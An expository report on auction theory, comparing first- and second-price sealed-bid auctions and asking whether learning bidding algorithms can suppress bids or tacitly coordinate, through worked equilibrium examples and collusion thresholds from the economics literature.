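# Does the second-price auction rule stop learning bidders from coordinating on low bids?

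## The two auction rules and what a learning bidder can see

In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits a single bid without seeing anyone else's, and the highest bid wins. The winner pays its own bid under the first-price rule and the second-highest bid under the second-price rule. A bidder that offers 10 when the best rival bid is 7 therefore pays 10 under the first-price rule and 7 under the second-price rule. Governments use first-price auctions to award public contracts and mining leases, while search engines sell advertising space under second-price rules, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020).

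The second-price auction is also called the Vickrey auction, after the economist William Vickrey. His 1961 paper, *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, showed that a bidder under this rule can do no better than truthful bidding, which means bidding exactly what the item is worth to it. A first-price bidder has to shade, or bid below its value, to gain anything from winning. Vickrey's argument gives a seller who worries about low bids a reason to choose the second-price rule. But bidders have to follow the argument to act on it, and many bidders in online advertising are now programs that find their bids by trial and error.

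Vickrey's argument and most later work on learning bidders assume private values, meaning that each bidder knows what the item is worth to it and would not revise that value after learning a rival's. The assumption fails for oil leases, because a company that saw a rival's geological tests would revise its own estimate. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls Vickrey's version, in which the values are also statistically independent, useful for analysis but rare in practice.

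Studies of learning bidders restrict bids to a grid, a finite list of evenly spaced amounts, because real bids come in cents and a simple algorithm needs a list of options to choose from. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, make every value and bid a multiple of some small unit, forbid bids above value and break ties at random. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, give two bidders a value of 1 each and a choice of 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. They deliberately leave out a bid of 1 because, if both bidders chose it, the price would be 1 and neither would earn anything, so they would have no reason to prefer that bid to a lower one.

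### Vickrey's argument

Suppose a bidder has value v and the highest bid among its rivals is m, which the bidder does not know and cannot change. If it bids more than m, it wins, pays m and gains v − m. If it bids less, it gains nothing. Its bid therefore determines whether it buys, but not the price it pays. The bidder wants to buy when m is below v and stay out when m is above v, and bidding exactly v achieves both.

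If the bidder instead bids b, which is lower than v, the result changes only when m falls between b and v. The truthful bid would then win at a profit, but the lower bid loses. If m is below b, both bids win and pay m, and if m is above v, both lose. Similarly, a bid above v changes the result only when m falls between v and that bid, in which case the higher bid wins at a price above what the item is worth.

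With a value of 10, the gains look like this:

| Bid | Best rival bid 3 | Best rival bid 7 | Best rival bid 12 | Best rival bid 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 (truthful) | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 7 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

Against a rival bid of 7, the truthful bid earns 3, as would a bid of 8, 9 or 50. Against a rival bid of 12, the truthful bid loses and earns nothing, as does every other bid below 12. Most entries in the table tie with the truthful bid. The bids of 6 and 13 each earn less than the truthful bid in one column out of four.

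Game theorists therefore call truthful bidding a weakly dominant strategy, because it is never worse than any other bid, and for each other bid there is some rival play against which it is better. The word "weakly" matters a great deal for learners. A strategy is strictly dominated if some single alternative does better whatever the opponents do. The bid of 6 is not strictly dominated, since against a rival bid of 15 every sensible bid earns the same payoff.

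Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, prove that a broad class of learning algorithms eventually almost never play strategies that would be removed by repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies. They apply this result to sellers competing on price, but the guarantee does not carry over to second-price auctions in general. An algorithm in their class has to drop an action only once another action has beaten it in nearly every past round. A bid of 10 beats a bid of 6 that often only if the highest rival bid is nearly always between them. If the highest rival bid is 3 half of the time, the two bids earn the same payoff in those rounds, and the algorithm may keep bidding 6.

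The choice of grid can change this. On the grid that Banchio and Skrzypacz use, a bid of 0.95 earns more than a bid of 0.05 against every possible rival bid. If the rival also bids 0.95, the high bidder ties and earns 0.025 on average, while the low bidder earns zero. Once 0.05 is removed for both bidders, 0.10 becomes strictly dominated, and so on up the grid until only 0.95 is left. Leaving out one bid at the top therefore turns a game with almost no strict dominance into one that can be solved completely by eliminating strictly dominated bids. When simulated second-price bidders turn out to be competitive, the grid may be part of the reason.

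Vickrey's proof has one condition, which is that bidders do not collude. "Collusion aside", he wrote, a bidder cannot lower the price it pays by bidding low, but its low bid can lower the price another bidder pays. If a bidder with a value of 6 faces one that bids 10, it loses and pays nothing whether it bids 6 or 1, while the seller collects 6 in the first case and 1 in the second.

### Shading, and why the seller should not care

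No such argument works for the first-price auction, where a truthful bidder earns zero whether it wins or loses. Shading its bid lets it profit when it wins but lowers its chance of winning, and how far it should shade depends on how its rivals bid.

Suppose there are two bidders, each with a value that chance draws from the range 0 to 1, every number being equally likely. Suppose also that the rival always bids half its value. Its bid is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5, so a bid of b (up to 0.5) wins with probability 2b. The expected gain is

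2b × (v − b).

This is zero at b = 0 and b = v, and it peaks at b = v/2. A bidder with a value of 0.8 should bid 0.4, which wins 80 percent of the time for an expected gain of 0.32. A bid of 0.3 or 0.5 would bring 0.30. Bidding half its value is therefore a bidder's best reply to a rival that does the same. When both do so, neither can gain by changing its bid alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. For N bidders, Vickrey gives the equilibrium bid as (N − 1)/N times the value, so with ten bidders each bids 90 percent of its value.

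The formula holds only if the rival follows it too. If the rival instead bids a quarter of its value, it never bids above 0.25. The bidder with a value of 0.8 should then lower its bid from 0.4 to 0.25, since bidding more would raise what it pays without improving its chance of winning. The best response to a rival's low bids is therefore to bid low as well. Under the second-price rule, the same bidder could keep bidding 0.8, and no other bid would earn it more, whatever the rival did.

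In the first-price auction, the seller receives half of the higher value. The higher of the two values averages two thirds, so expected revenue is one third. In the second-price auction, the bidders are truthful and the seller receives the lower value, which also averages one third. Average revenue is therefore the same under both rules, but revenue from individual sales can differ. If the values are 0.9 and 0.8, the seller receives 0.45 under the first-price rule and 0.80 under the second-price rule. If they are 0.9 and 0.2, it receives 0.45 and 0.20. Vickrey calculated that expected revenue with N bidders is (N − 1)/(N + 1) under both rules, and noted that second-price revenue varies more. With two bidders, its variance is four times as large.

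This is the simplest case of revenue equivalence. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Roger Myerson showed in 1981 that revenue equivalence covers any auction that gives the item to the bidder who values it most, provided that bidders are indifferent to risk and draw their values from the same distribution, and that a bidder with the lowest possible value expects to pay nothing. The result breaks down when bidders draw their values from different distributions. In one of Vickrey's examples, everybody knows one bidder's value, and the other bidder's value is drawn from 0 to 1. The first-price rule brings in more revenue than the second-price rule if the known value is above about 0.43, and less if it is below.

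Revenue equivalence is a good benchmark because both rules bring the seller the same average revenue when symmetric, risk-neutral bidders follow the theory. If programs with symmetric values bring in much less under one rule than under the other, the cause has to be how they arrive at their bids.

### The learning bidder

A learning bidder knows its own value, submits a bid, sees some outcome, adjusts and bids again. Kolumbus and Nisan describe the usual case, in which an advertiser types its value into a website and a program bids on its behalf in a long run of auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz roughly estimate that the New York Times website alone could sell over 25 million ad views a day at one ad per page. An individual advertiser would want only some of them, but that can still give its program thousands of auctions a day to learn from.

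Vickrey thought a great advantage of the second-price rule was that bidders could consider only what the item was worth to them, without sizing up the market. *Optimal No-regret Learning in Repeated First-price Auctions* (2020) likewise holds that in repeated auctions, bidders have to learn about their rivals' bids under the first-price rule but not under the second-price rule. That is right for a bidder programmed to bid its value. A general-purpose learner has to find out from its own payoffs that it can't do better than bidding its value, and those payoffs depend on what its rivals bid.

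Suppose the bidder with a value of 10 faces one rival that always bids 3. Under the second-price rule, bids of 4, 7 and 10 all earn 7 in every auction, so the bidder cannot tell which is better even after a million auctions. If the rival always bids 12, the same three bids all earn zero. A learner finds out that 10 is better than 4 only if rivals sometimes bid between 4 and 10. Payoffs under the first-price rule are far more informative. Against a rival that always bids 3, bids of 4, 7 and 10 earn 6, 3 and 0. But these payoffs lead the learner toward bidding just above the rival.

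How fast this happens depends on what the seller reveals. With own-outcome feedback, the bidder learns only whether it won and what it paid. Computer scientists call learning from such feedback a bandit problem, after the slot machine, because a gambler sees what the chosen machine pays and nothing about the others. With full feedback, the bidder learns enough after each auction, such as the highest rival bid, to compute what every possible bid would have earned. Banchio and Skrzypacz point out that Google began giving buyers the minimum bid needed to win when it moved its display-advertising auctions to the first-price rule in 2019. *Learning to Bid in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Budgets* (2023) includes an intermediate case, one-sided feedback, in which a bidder sees the highest competing bid only when it loses.

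A bidder that sees only its own outcome learns more from winning a second-price auction than from winning a first-price one. Say the bidder with a value of 10 bids 8. If it wins a second-price auction and pays 7, that price is the best rival bid, so the bidder can work out the payoff of every bid it might have made. If it wins a first-price auction, it pays 8 and knows only that the best rival bid was no higher than 8, so it cannot tell whether a bid of 5 would have won. A loser under either rule knows that bids below 8 would also have lost, but not whether a higher bid would have won. Many algorithms do not use the extra information that a second-price winner gets. In the main simulations by Banchio and Skrzypacz, each program updates only its estimate for the bid it made, not its estimates for the other 18 possible bids.

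*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives upper bounds on how far a good algorithm can fall short, per round, of the best single fixed action in hindsight. With 19 possible bids and 10,000 auctions, the bound is about 3 percent of the largest possible payoff under full feedback and about 20 percent when the learner sees only the payoff of its own bid. These bounds give a rough sense of how much the missing information matters, though actual learners may do much better.

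Learning can be harder when bids aren't limited to a grid. *The Role of Transparency in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Unknown Valuations* (2023) studies bidders that learn an item's value only by winning it. If they get no other feedback and nothing restricts how values and rival bids vary, then in some settings every algorithm falls short of the best bid by a fixed amount per auction, however long it learns, because the best bid can lie in a range so narrow that the bidder never tries it. Learning is easier for a bidder that knows its value and chooses from 19 bids.

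Studies also differ in whether bidders' values change between auctions. With persistent values, each bidder has the same value in every auction. Kolumbus and Nisan assume this, as do Banchio and Skrzypacz. With redrawn values, each bidder gets a new random value before every auction, as in Vickrey's parlour game, where players draw cards from a deck.

Persistent values make learning easier for a bidder that wins, but they can leave a bidder that always loses with nothing to learn from. Suppose two bidders have persistent values of 10 and 6. Once the first has settled on a bid above 6, the second earns zero from every bid up to its value, so its payoffs no longer favour bidding 6 over bidding 1. Its bid still sets the price the first bidder pays. Whether that bid stays near 6 or drifts lower depends on the details of the second bidder's algorithm, which are discussed later with the theorems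 on learning.

When values are redrawn for each auction, no bidder is a permanent loser, because a bidder with a low value in one auction may have a high value in the next. But each bidder must then learn a rule that gives a bid for every value, instead of a single bid. In *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023), each bidder runs 21 copies of its learning algorithm, one for each possible value, and each copy learns only from the auctions in which its value comes up.

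### Low bids with and without coordination

In this report, bid suppression means that bids, and therefore revenue, are below the equilibrium level for a one-shot auction, whatever the cause. A first-price bidder that offers half its value in the uniform example is not suppressing its bid, because half is the equilibrium bid. Tacit coordination is bid suppression that the bidders sustain jointly without communicating.

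Much of the literature uses "collusion" for both, but not everyone agrees with this usage. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) describes the dispute for sellers, where the harm is high prices. The economist Joseph Harrington reserves the word for strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for deviating. Others reply that customers pay the high price either way. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) quotes a well-known simulation study by Calvano and colleagues, who side with Harrington and want to distinguish collusion from a mere "failure to optimize".

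An investigator who looks only for punishment can miss some cases, however, because *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that learning firms can hold prices up without a punishment scheme. The OECD's description of tacit collusion, which *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) quotes, is also less demanding than Harrington's. It requires only that each participant independently chooses the strategy that maximises its own profit and that the outcome is still not competitive.

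There is a similar disagreement about auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz describe the low first-price bids in their simulations as tacitly collusive. Hartline classifies the same simulations as statistical mistakes, because the programs treat a rival that is also learning as if it were a stable environment. The programs also keep no record of the previous round, which Hartline notes an algorithm needs in order to learn a strategy like tit-for-tat, where a bidder answers each of a rival's moves in kind. Although the seller loses the same revenue on either reading, Hartline's seems better if "collusion" means something like a scheme.

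The cause still matters to a seller who wants to fix the problem. Suppose the bidders' values are again 10 and 6, and the weaker bidder bids 1 in a second-price auction, so the seller gets 1 instead of the 6 it should get. This may be only bid suppression, where the weaker bidder's payoffs never gave it a reason to bid more. A different algorithm or new competition might then fix the problem. But the two bidders may instead be tacitly coordinating by taking turns, each bidding low in one auction because the other will do the same in the next. In that case, a more sophisticated algorithm could make the problem worse.

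So we need to find out whether the second-price rule keeps bids at the one-shot equilibrium level when bidders learn from their own wins and payments. Where it doesn't, we also need to find out whether the bidders are holding each other's bids down or just no longer get any reason to raise them.

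## One-shot theory: which outcomes each rule allows

In a single auction, the second-price rule has a large family of Nash equilibria, even though truthful bidding is weakly dominant. In some of them the seller receives nothing. Under standard assumptions, the first-price rule has only one equilibrium, apart from differences of one step on the bid grid.

Learning bidders can get stuck at these equilibria. If each program's bid is already a best reply to the other's, neither will find a bid that pays better. This is true even if neither program knows the other's value.

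### Low prices under the second-price rule

Suppose one bidder has a value of 1 and the other a value of 0.5. If both bid truthfully, the high-value bidder wins and pays 0.5. If instead the high-value bidder bids 0.9 and the low-value bidder bids 0.1, the high-value bidder wins, pays 0.1 and gains 0.9. No other bid would lower its price. The low-value bidder gains nothing, but it could win only by bidding at least 0.9, and it would then pay 0.9 for something it values at 0.5. Neither bidder can gain by changing its bid alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

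By the same reasoning, any bid above 0.5 from the high-value bidder and any bid from 0 to 0.5 from the low-value bidder form an equilibrium, so the price can be anything from 0 to 0.5. Kolumbus and Nisan point out that these equilibria exist even when nobody can bid above value, unlike a better-known family that depends on overbidding.

In an overbidding equilibrium, the low-value bidder might bid 1.2 while the high-value bidder bids 0. The low-value bidder wins and pays nothing, and the high-value bidder would have to pay 1.2 to win instead. If the low-value bidder's value were 0.01, the same bids would still be an equilibrium, and 99 percent of the possible benefit from the sale would be lost. *Liquid Price of Anarchy* (2015) notes that this kind of loss can be arbitrarily large even with a single item for sale, and that researchers usually assume bidders don't overbid for this reason.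 That assumption doesn't rule out underbidding, and it removes some equilibria that are good for the seller. For example, if the low-value bidder bids 0.8 and the high-value bidder bids 1, the price is 0.8 and neither can gain by changing its bid.

Low-price equilibria also exist when bidders don't know each other's values. In an example from *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020), all values lie between 0 and 1, one bidder always bids 1, and everyone else always bids 0. The price is then zero whatever the values are. The bidder who bids 1 is usually bidding more than its value, but it loses nothing by doing so because it wins at a price of zero.

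Blume and Heidhues (2004), in *All equilibria of the Vickrey auction*, worked out every equilibrium for three or more bidders with independent private values. Some are less extreme than the zero-price example. Blume, Heidhues and colleagues, in *All equilibria of the multi-unit Vickrey auction*, describe a family of equilibria built around a threshold. For example, with a single item, three bidders and a threshold of 0.4, every bidder with a value above 0.4 bids truthfully. One particular bidder bids 0.4 whenever its value is below 0.4, and the other two bid zero whenever theirs are. The first bidder can safely overbid because its rivals never bid between 0 and 0.4. When the other two have values below 0.4, they cannot win with a bid below 0.4, and they don't want to win at 0.4 or more.

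If all three values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, truthful bidding earns the seller 0.50 on average. The equilibrium with a threshold of 0.4 earns the seller about 0.49, and the one with a threshold of 0.8 earns about 0.30. At a threshold of 1, the equilibrium is the zero-price example. The loss to a second-price seller can therefore range from almost nothing to all of its revenue, depending on which equilibrium the bidders reach.

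Blume and Heidhues also prove that any effective reserve price makes the equilibrium unique. A reserve price is the seller's minimum price, and it is effective if some possible values fall below it. With a reserve of 0.1 in the zero-price example, the aggressive bidder stays out whenever its value is below 0.1. The other bidders can then sometimes win at a profit, so always bidding zero is no longer a best reply.

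The proof requires at least three bidders. With two bidders and a reserve of 0.1, one can bid 1 whenever its value is above 0.1 while the other bids exactly 0.1 whenever its value is at least 0.1, and neither gains by changing its strategy. A reserve also has less effect when values are fixed. With values of 1 and 0.5, a reserve of 0.1 only raises the lowest equilibrium price from 0 to 0.1. Both points limit how far the theorem applies to studies with two bidders and persistent values.

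A seller can lose a lot of revenue by not setting a reserve price. In 1990, New Zealand's government sold radio spectrum licences through second-price auctions without one. According to *Learning in repeated auctions*, the government expected about NZ$250 million but received about NZ$36 million, and many licences had a huge gap between the top two bids. The runners-up may have had low values, so the bidders weren't necessarily in a low-price equilibrium. A reserve price would have helped the government in either case.

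### Why economists usually set the low prices aside

For the low-value bidder, a bid of 0.5 weakly dominates every lower bid. Many economists exclude equilibria in which anyone uses a weakly dominated bid. In *The importance of being discrete*, Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon (2020) apply this restriction to auctions in which values and bids lie on the same grid. If ties are broken at random, truthful bidding is then the only second-price equilibrium. If a tied bidder cannot win, bidding one step above value is also an equilibrium.

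One defence of the restriction is that opponents sometimes make mistakes, or "tremble". If the high-value bidder occasionally bids 0.3 by accident, the low-value bidder does better bidding 0.5 than 0.1. Even very rare mistakes make a perfectly rational bidder prefer the truthful bid.

A learner also has to notice the difference in its payoffs. Suppose the high-value bidder normally bids 0.9 but once in a hundred auctions picks a bid at random between 0 and 1. If the low-value bidder bids its true value of 0.5, it wins one auction in 200 and gains 0.00125 per auction on average. If it bids 0.1, it gains 0.00045. The truthful bid earns only 0.0008 more per auction, and with either bid the payoff is zero in almost every auction. We therefore shouldn't assume that learners avoid weakly dominated bids, even though economists usually rule those bids out.

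### The first-price rule with known values

Prices this low are not equilibrium prices under the first-price rule. Suppose the values are again 1 and 0.5, and the high-value bidder wins with a bid of 0.3. The low-value bidder could then bid 0.31, win, and gain 0.19. The same argument rules out every price below 0.5.

Prices above 0.5 are possible, but only if the low-value bidder overbids. *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* (Feldman, Lucier and Nisan, 2016) describes equilibria in which both bidders make the same bid and the high-value bidder wins the tie. In our example, both could bid 0.8. The high-value bidder would lose if it bid less. The low-value bidder would win if it bid more, but it would pay 0.8 for something worth 0.5 to it. Its bid of 0.8 is safe only because it loses the tie. If nobody overbids, the only equilibrium price is 0.5.

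The equilibrium prices with values of 1 and 0.5 are:

| | Second-price rule | First-price rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody bids above value | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Overbidding allowed | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |

Both the first-price and second-price rules can have many equilibria, but the extra first-price equilibria all favour the seller. Ruling out overbidding removes those extra equilibria but leaves the low-price equilibria of the second-price auction.

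The lower limit on first-price revenue holds even when bidders randomise. *On the Efficiency of All-Pay Mechanisms* (2015) proves that revenue in any such equilibrium lies between the two highest values. Feldman and colleagues extend the lower limit to correlated equilibria, in which bidders receive private, possibly linked recommendations and none gains by departing from its own. If the winning bid were sometimes below the second-highest value, at least one of the two highest-value bidders would win no more than half of the sales in a narrow range at the very bottom of the winning prices. Whenever its recommendation was that low, that bidder could instead bid just above the range. It would pay only slightly more for the sales it already won and would also win those it had been losing, so such low prices can't be part of the equilibrium. This argument works only if bidders can respond to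 their particular recommendation, so it fails for the weaker coarse correlated equilibria that matter for no-regret learners.

*Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games* (2025) shows that a first-price auction with known values is mathematically equivalent to Bertrand competition, where customers buy from whichever firm charges least. Outbidding a rival by one step corresponds to undercutting a rival firm's price by one step, so the firms face the same incentives as the bidders.

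On a grid with random tie-breaking, the first-price outcome is only nearly unique. With steps of 0.05 and no overbidding, the high-value bidder can win at 0.50 against a bid of 0.45, or at 0.55 against a bid of 0.50. A winning bid of 0.45 is too low because the low-value bidder could match it and make a small profit half the time.

### The first-price rule with private values

When chance draws each bidder's value and only that bidder sees it, an equilibrium consists of a rule that gives a bid for every value. If all bidders draw from the same distribution, *Learning in repeated auctions* gives the equilibrium bid for a value x as

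β(x) = E[highest rival value | highest rival value < x].

In words, each bidder assumes that it has the highest value and bids what it would then expect the second-highest value to be. With two bidders and values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the bid is half of x. The bid also equals what the bidder would expect to pay after winning a truthful second-price auction, so average revenue is the same under both rules. This revenue equivalence holds only for the truthful second-price equilibrium, not for one in which the seller gets zero.

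*The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) credits Chawla and Hartline with proving in 2013 that the equilibrium is unique in symmetric first-price auctions. Maskin and Riley (2003), in *Uniqueness of equilibrium in sealed high-bid auctions*, had proved a version that also covers bidders with different value distributions. For two bidders, they assume that:

- values are private and independent, and each lies between a finite minimum and maximum;
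- each bidder has its lowest possible value with positive probability, a condition the seller can meet by setting a reserve slightly above that value;
- nobody bids above value;
- bidders with higher values are more willing to raise their bids for a better chance of winning, which holds for ordinary risk-neutral bidders.

For more than two bidders, Maskin and Riley also assume that everyone has the same highest possible value and that bidders with equal values have the same preferences. Bidders may be risk-neutral or risk-averse, as long as their risk aversion does not increase with their value. Maskin and Riley conjecture that there are infinitely many asymmetric equilibria if values have no upper limit.

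In some other auction-like games, one bidder can profit from a reputation for aggression even when all bidders start out alike. In the second-price equilibrium where the winner pays zero, one bidder's aggression keeps everyone else out. Under the first-price rule, an aggressive bidder has to pay its own high bid, so it would rather bid less once its rivals give up.

The proof treats equilibrium bids as solutions to a set of differential equations. Two different equilibria would need different highest bids. The two solutions would then stay apart all the way down to the lowest winning bid, where they must meet, so there can be only one equilibrium.

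Other theorems relax some of these assumptions. Lebrun (2004), in *Uniqueness of the Equilibrium in First-Price Auctions*, allows bidders to have different value distributions if those distributions satisfy a technical condition near their lowest values. McAdams (2007), in *Uniqueness in symmetric first-price auctions with affiliation*, allows values to be related across bidders. He shows that when bidders are symmetric and risk-averse, only one equilibrium has bids that rise with the bidder's information.

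Even under Maskin and Riley's conditions, the theorem covers only bids that have some chance of winning. In their example, a weak bidder's value lies between 0 and 1 and a strong bidder's between 3 and 4. The strong bidder always bids 1. The weak bidder may bid its value or the square of its value without changing the strong bidder's best reply. A weak bidder with a value of 0.5 could bid 0.5 or 0.25, and the seller would get 1 either way. Under the second-price rule, the seller would get the weak bidder's bid instead.

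Grids complicate the first-price theorems a little. With two bidders, evenly distributed values and a rule that tied bidders don't win, Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon find exactly two symmetric equilibria without randomisation. Bidders bid half their value in both, rounded up to the grid in one and down in the other. With three bidders and the same tie rule, no such equilibrium exists if there are five or more possible values. Ahunbay and Bichler (2024) also caution, in *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, that a grid auction may have several equilibria when the continuous version has one. For a seller, these differences are usually small compared with the gap between a price of 0 and a price of 0.5.

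### Where the common belief is right

First-price outcomes are harder to predict than second-price outcomes if bidders may be wrong about each other. In a Nash equilibrium, every bidder correctly anticipates how the others bid. *Rationalizable Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2000) drops that requirement and assumes only that bidders are rational, think any positive bid has some chance of winning, and expect their rivals to reason in the same way.

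This leaves many first-price bids. With two bidders and values spread evenly from 0 to 1, a bidder with a value of 0.8 bids 0.4 in equilibrium. But every positive bid below 0.4 is also reasonable for some belief about the rival, since a bidder that expects very low bids should bid low too. Some higher bids are also reasonable, but a bid of 0.7 is not, because it earns at most 0.10, while a bid of 0.4 earns at least 0.16 on average even against a rival that bids its full value.

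Under similar assumptions about beliefs, second-price bidders bid their values. Battigalli and Siniscalchi conclude that when beliefs can be wrong, the second-price rule may raise more or less revenue than the first-price rule. Competition can narrow the range of first-price bids. In *Rationalizable outcomes of large private-value first-price discrete auctions*, Dekel and Wolinsky (2003) show that repeated deletion leaves only the bid just below value if beliefs meet a certain condition and there are enough bidders for a fixed bid grid.

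Learning might eventually correct mistaken beliefs, but Battigalli and Siniscalchi doubt it does so reliably. Bidders usually get poor feedback about how their rivals choose bids, and a fixed group that meets repeatedly might learn to collude instead.

### Deleting bids on a grid

One way to test which outcomes each rule allows is to repeatedly delete strictly dominated bids, which doesn't require assuming that bidders have correct beliefs or play an equilibrium. The derivation below is this report's own and uses the bid grid from Banchio and Skrzypacz, which runs from 0.05 to 0.95, with ties broken at random.

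Under the second-price rule, when both bidders have a value of 1, deletion removes every bid except 0.95. It has to start with the lowest bid and move up. Against a rival bid of 0.05, a bid of 0.10 earns as much as 0.95, so a bidder can delete 0.10 only after the rival has deleted 0.05.

Under the first-price rule, no single bid strictly dominates 0.05. Only 0.95 earns anything against a rival bid of 0.95, so it is the only candidate. But it earns just 0.05 against a rival bid of 0.05, where the low bid earns 0.475 on average from winning half of the ties. A mixture of bids does better. Suppose the bidder chooses 0.10 nine times out of ten and 0.95 otherwise:

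| Own bid | Rival bids 0.05 | Rival bids 0.10 | Rival bids 0.50 | Rival bids 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.475 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Mixture of 0.10 and 0.95 | 0.815 | 0.41 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |

The mixture earns more than a bid of 0.05 does in every column of the table and in the cases the table leaves out. After both bidders delete 0.05, a mixture of 0.15 and 0.95 eliminates 0.10, and the elimination continues in this way until only 0.90 and 0.95 are left.

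Deletion stops there. If both bidders choose 0.90, each earns 0.05 on average, and raising the bid to 0.95 would also earn 0.05. So (0.90, 0.90) is a weak equilibrium, in which a bidder who switches to 0.95 neither gains nor loses. The first-price rule therefore has a second equilibrium on this grid, in addition to both bidding 0.95. Banchio and Skrzypacz say that bidding 0.95 is the only one-shot equilibrium under either rule, but on this grid that is true only of the second-price rule.

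The need for mixtures matters more for learning, because Nisan and Zerah's theorem covers only bids that a single other bid outperforms in nearly every round. On this grid, the theorem can guarantee that second-price bidders with equal values reach 0.95. It gives no such guarantee for first-price bidders, because no single bid outperforms the bids that the mixture rules out.

The second-price advantage disappears when the values are 1 and 0.5 and nobody overbids. The high-value bidder can delete 0.05 but not 0.10, which earns as much as any higher bid when the rival bids 0.05. The low-value bidder can delete nothing, because every bid or mixture of bids earns it zero when the rival bids 0.55 or more. Deletion therefore stops after one step, and the low-value bidder can still bid anything from 0.05 to 0.50.

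Deletion also stalls under the first-price rule in this case. The high-value bidder can delete every bid above 0.55, since 0.55 always wins, and can delete 0.05, since a mixture of other bids dominates it. But the low-value bidder still earns zero from every bid against 0.55, so it can't delete any of its bids. The first-price seller avoids a low price because the high-value bidder gains by lowering its bid when its rival bids low, and the rival can then profitably outbid it.

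If the bidders delete weakly dominated bids instead, the outcome of the second-price game depends on who goes first. If both delete at the same time, the low-value bidder keeps only the bid of 0.50 and the seller gets 0.50. If the high-value bidder goes first, it keeps only bids of 0.55 and above. The low-value bidder then loses whatever it bids, so none of its bids is weakly dominated any longer, and the price can be as low as 0.05. Learning could have the same result if the high-value bidder settles on high bids before its rival has learned to bid 0.50.

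## Repeated-game theory: what patient bidders could sustain

When the same bidders keep meeting, a high bid now may provoke high bids later. Game theorists call this a repeated game, in which each player can base its next move on what happened before. If bidders care enough about later auctions, very low prices can be equilibrium prices under both rules. This holds even for two bidders with values of 1 on the 19-bid grid, where bidding 0.95 is the only equilibrium in a single auction under the second-price rule.

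Banchio and Skrzypacz calculate how patient the bidders must be. They measure patience with a discount factor, γ, which is what one unit of profit in the next auction is worth now. A unit of profit two auctions away is worth γ², and a profit of x in every auction, starting now, is worth x/(1 − γ) in total. An advertiser that enters 1,000 auctions a day and discounts money at 5 percent a year has a discount factor above 0.999999 between auctions. Its bidding program may use a lower discount factor, since the program's designer chooses it.

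### Bidding low together

Suppose both bidders bid 0.05 until either bids something else, after which both bid 0.95 forever. The threat to switch is credible because 0.95 is a best reply to 0.95. While both bid 0.05, each wins half of the auctions and earns an average of 0.475 per auction. After the switch, each earns an average of 0.025.

Under the first-price rule, the best way to cheat is to bid 0.10, which wins for certain and earns 0.90 once. Cheating doesn't pay if

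0.475/(1 − γ) ≥ 0.90 + γ × 0.025/(1 − γ).

The left side is the value of staying with the low bids, and the right side is the one-off gain plus the value of competing from the next auction on. Multiplying through by 1 − γ gives 0.475 ≥ 0.90 − 0.875γ, so γ must be at least 0.49. Under the second-price rule, a cheating bidder pays its rival's bid of 0.05 and earns 0.95 instead of 0.90, so the threshold rises slightly, to 0.51.

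The same steps work for a grid of m evenly spaced bids. Measured in grid steps, winning at the lowest bid earns m, winning at the next bid earns m − 1, and winning at the highest bid earns 1. The first-price condition becomes

m/(2(1 − γ)) ≥ (m − 1) + γ/(2(1 − γ)),

which simplifies to γ ≥ (m − 2)/(2m − 3). For the second-price rule, m replaces m − 1 on the right, and the result is γ ≥ m/(2m − 1). Both thresholds approach one half as the grid gets finer. With 19 bids and a discount factor of exactly 0.5, first-price bidders can sustain the low price and second-price bidders just fail to, but nobody should choose an auction rule on the strength of that difference.

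The same argument applies to common bids other than 0.05. To sustain a common bid of 0.50, bidders need a discount factor γ of at least 0.47 under the first-price rule and 0.53 under the second-price rule. Once γ is above two thirds, they can sustain every common bid on the grid under either rule. Under the first-price rule, they can sustain a common bid of 0.90 even with a discount factor of zero, because it is a one-shot equilibrium, as Banchio and Skrzypacz note in the September 2022 version of their paper.

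Equal low bids are vulnerable because each bidder has to notice when the other cheats. With own-outcome feedback, a losing bidder cannot tell whether it lost a fair tie at 0.05 or was outbid. A long losing streak would be suspicious, but a bidder that punishes losing streaks will sometimes punish an honest rival. The thresholds above assume that both bidders see both bids after every auction.

### Taking turns

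Bidders can avoid this problem by taking turns to win, which economists call bid rotation. One wins the odd-numbered auctions and the other the even-numbered ones. If the wrong bidder wins, both bid 0.95 from then on. With two bidders, each can tell who won from its own result.

Under the first-price rule, the bidder whose turn it is bids 0.10 and the other bids 0.05. The second bidder earns nothing today but 0.90 in the next auction and in every second auction after that. Banchio and Skrzypacz compare this with grabbing today's item as well:

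γ × 0.90/(1 − γ²) ≥ 0.90 + γ × 0.025/(1 − γ).

The condition holds if γ is at least 0.63. On a very fine grid, the winner pays almost nothing and bidders earn almost nothing by competing, so the condition simplifies to γ/(1 − γ²) ≥ 1, or equivalently γ + γ² ≥ 1, which holds when γ is at least (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.62. Turn-taking needs more patience than equal low bids because cheating raises a bidder's chance of winning from zero to one, instead of from one half to one.

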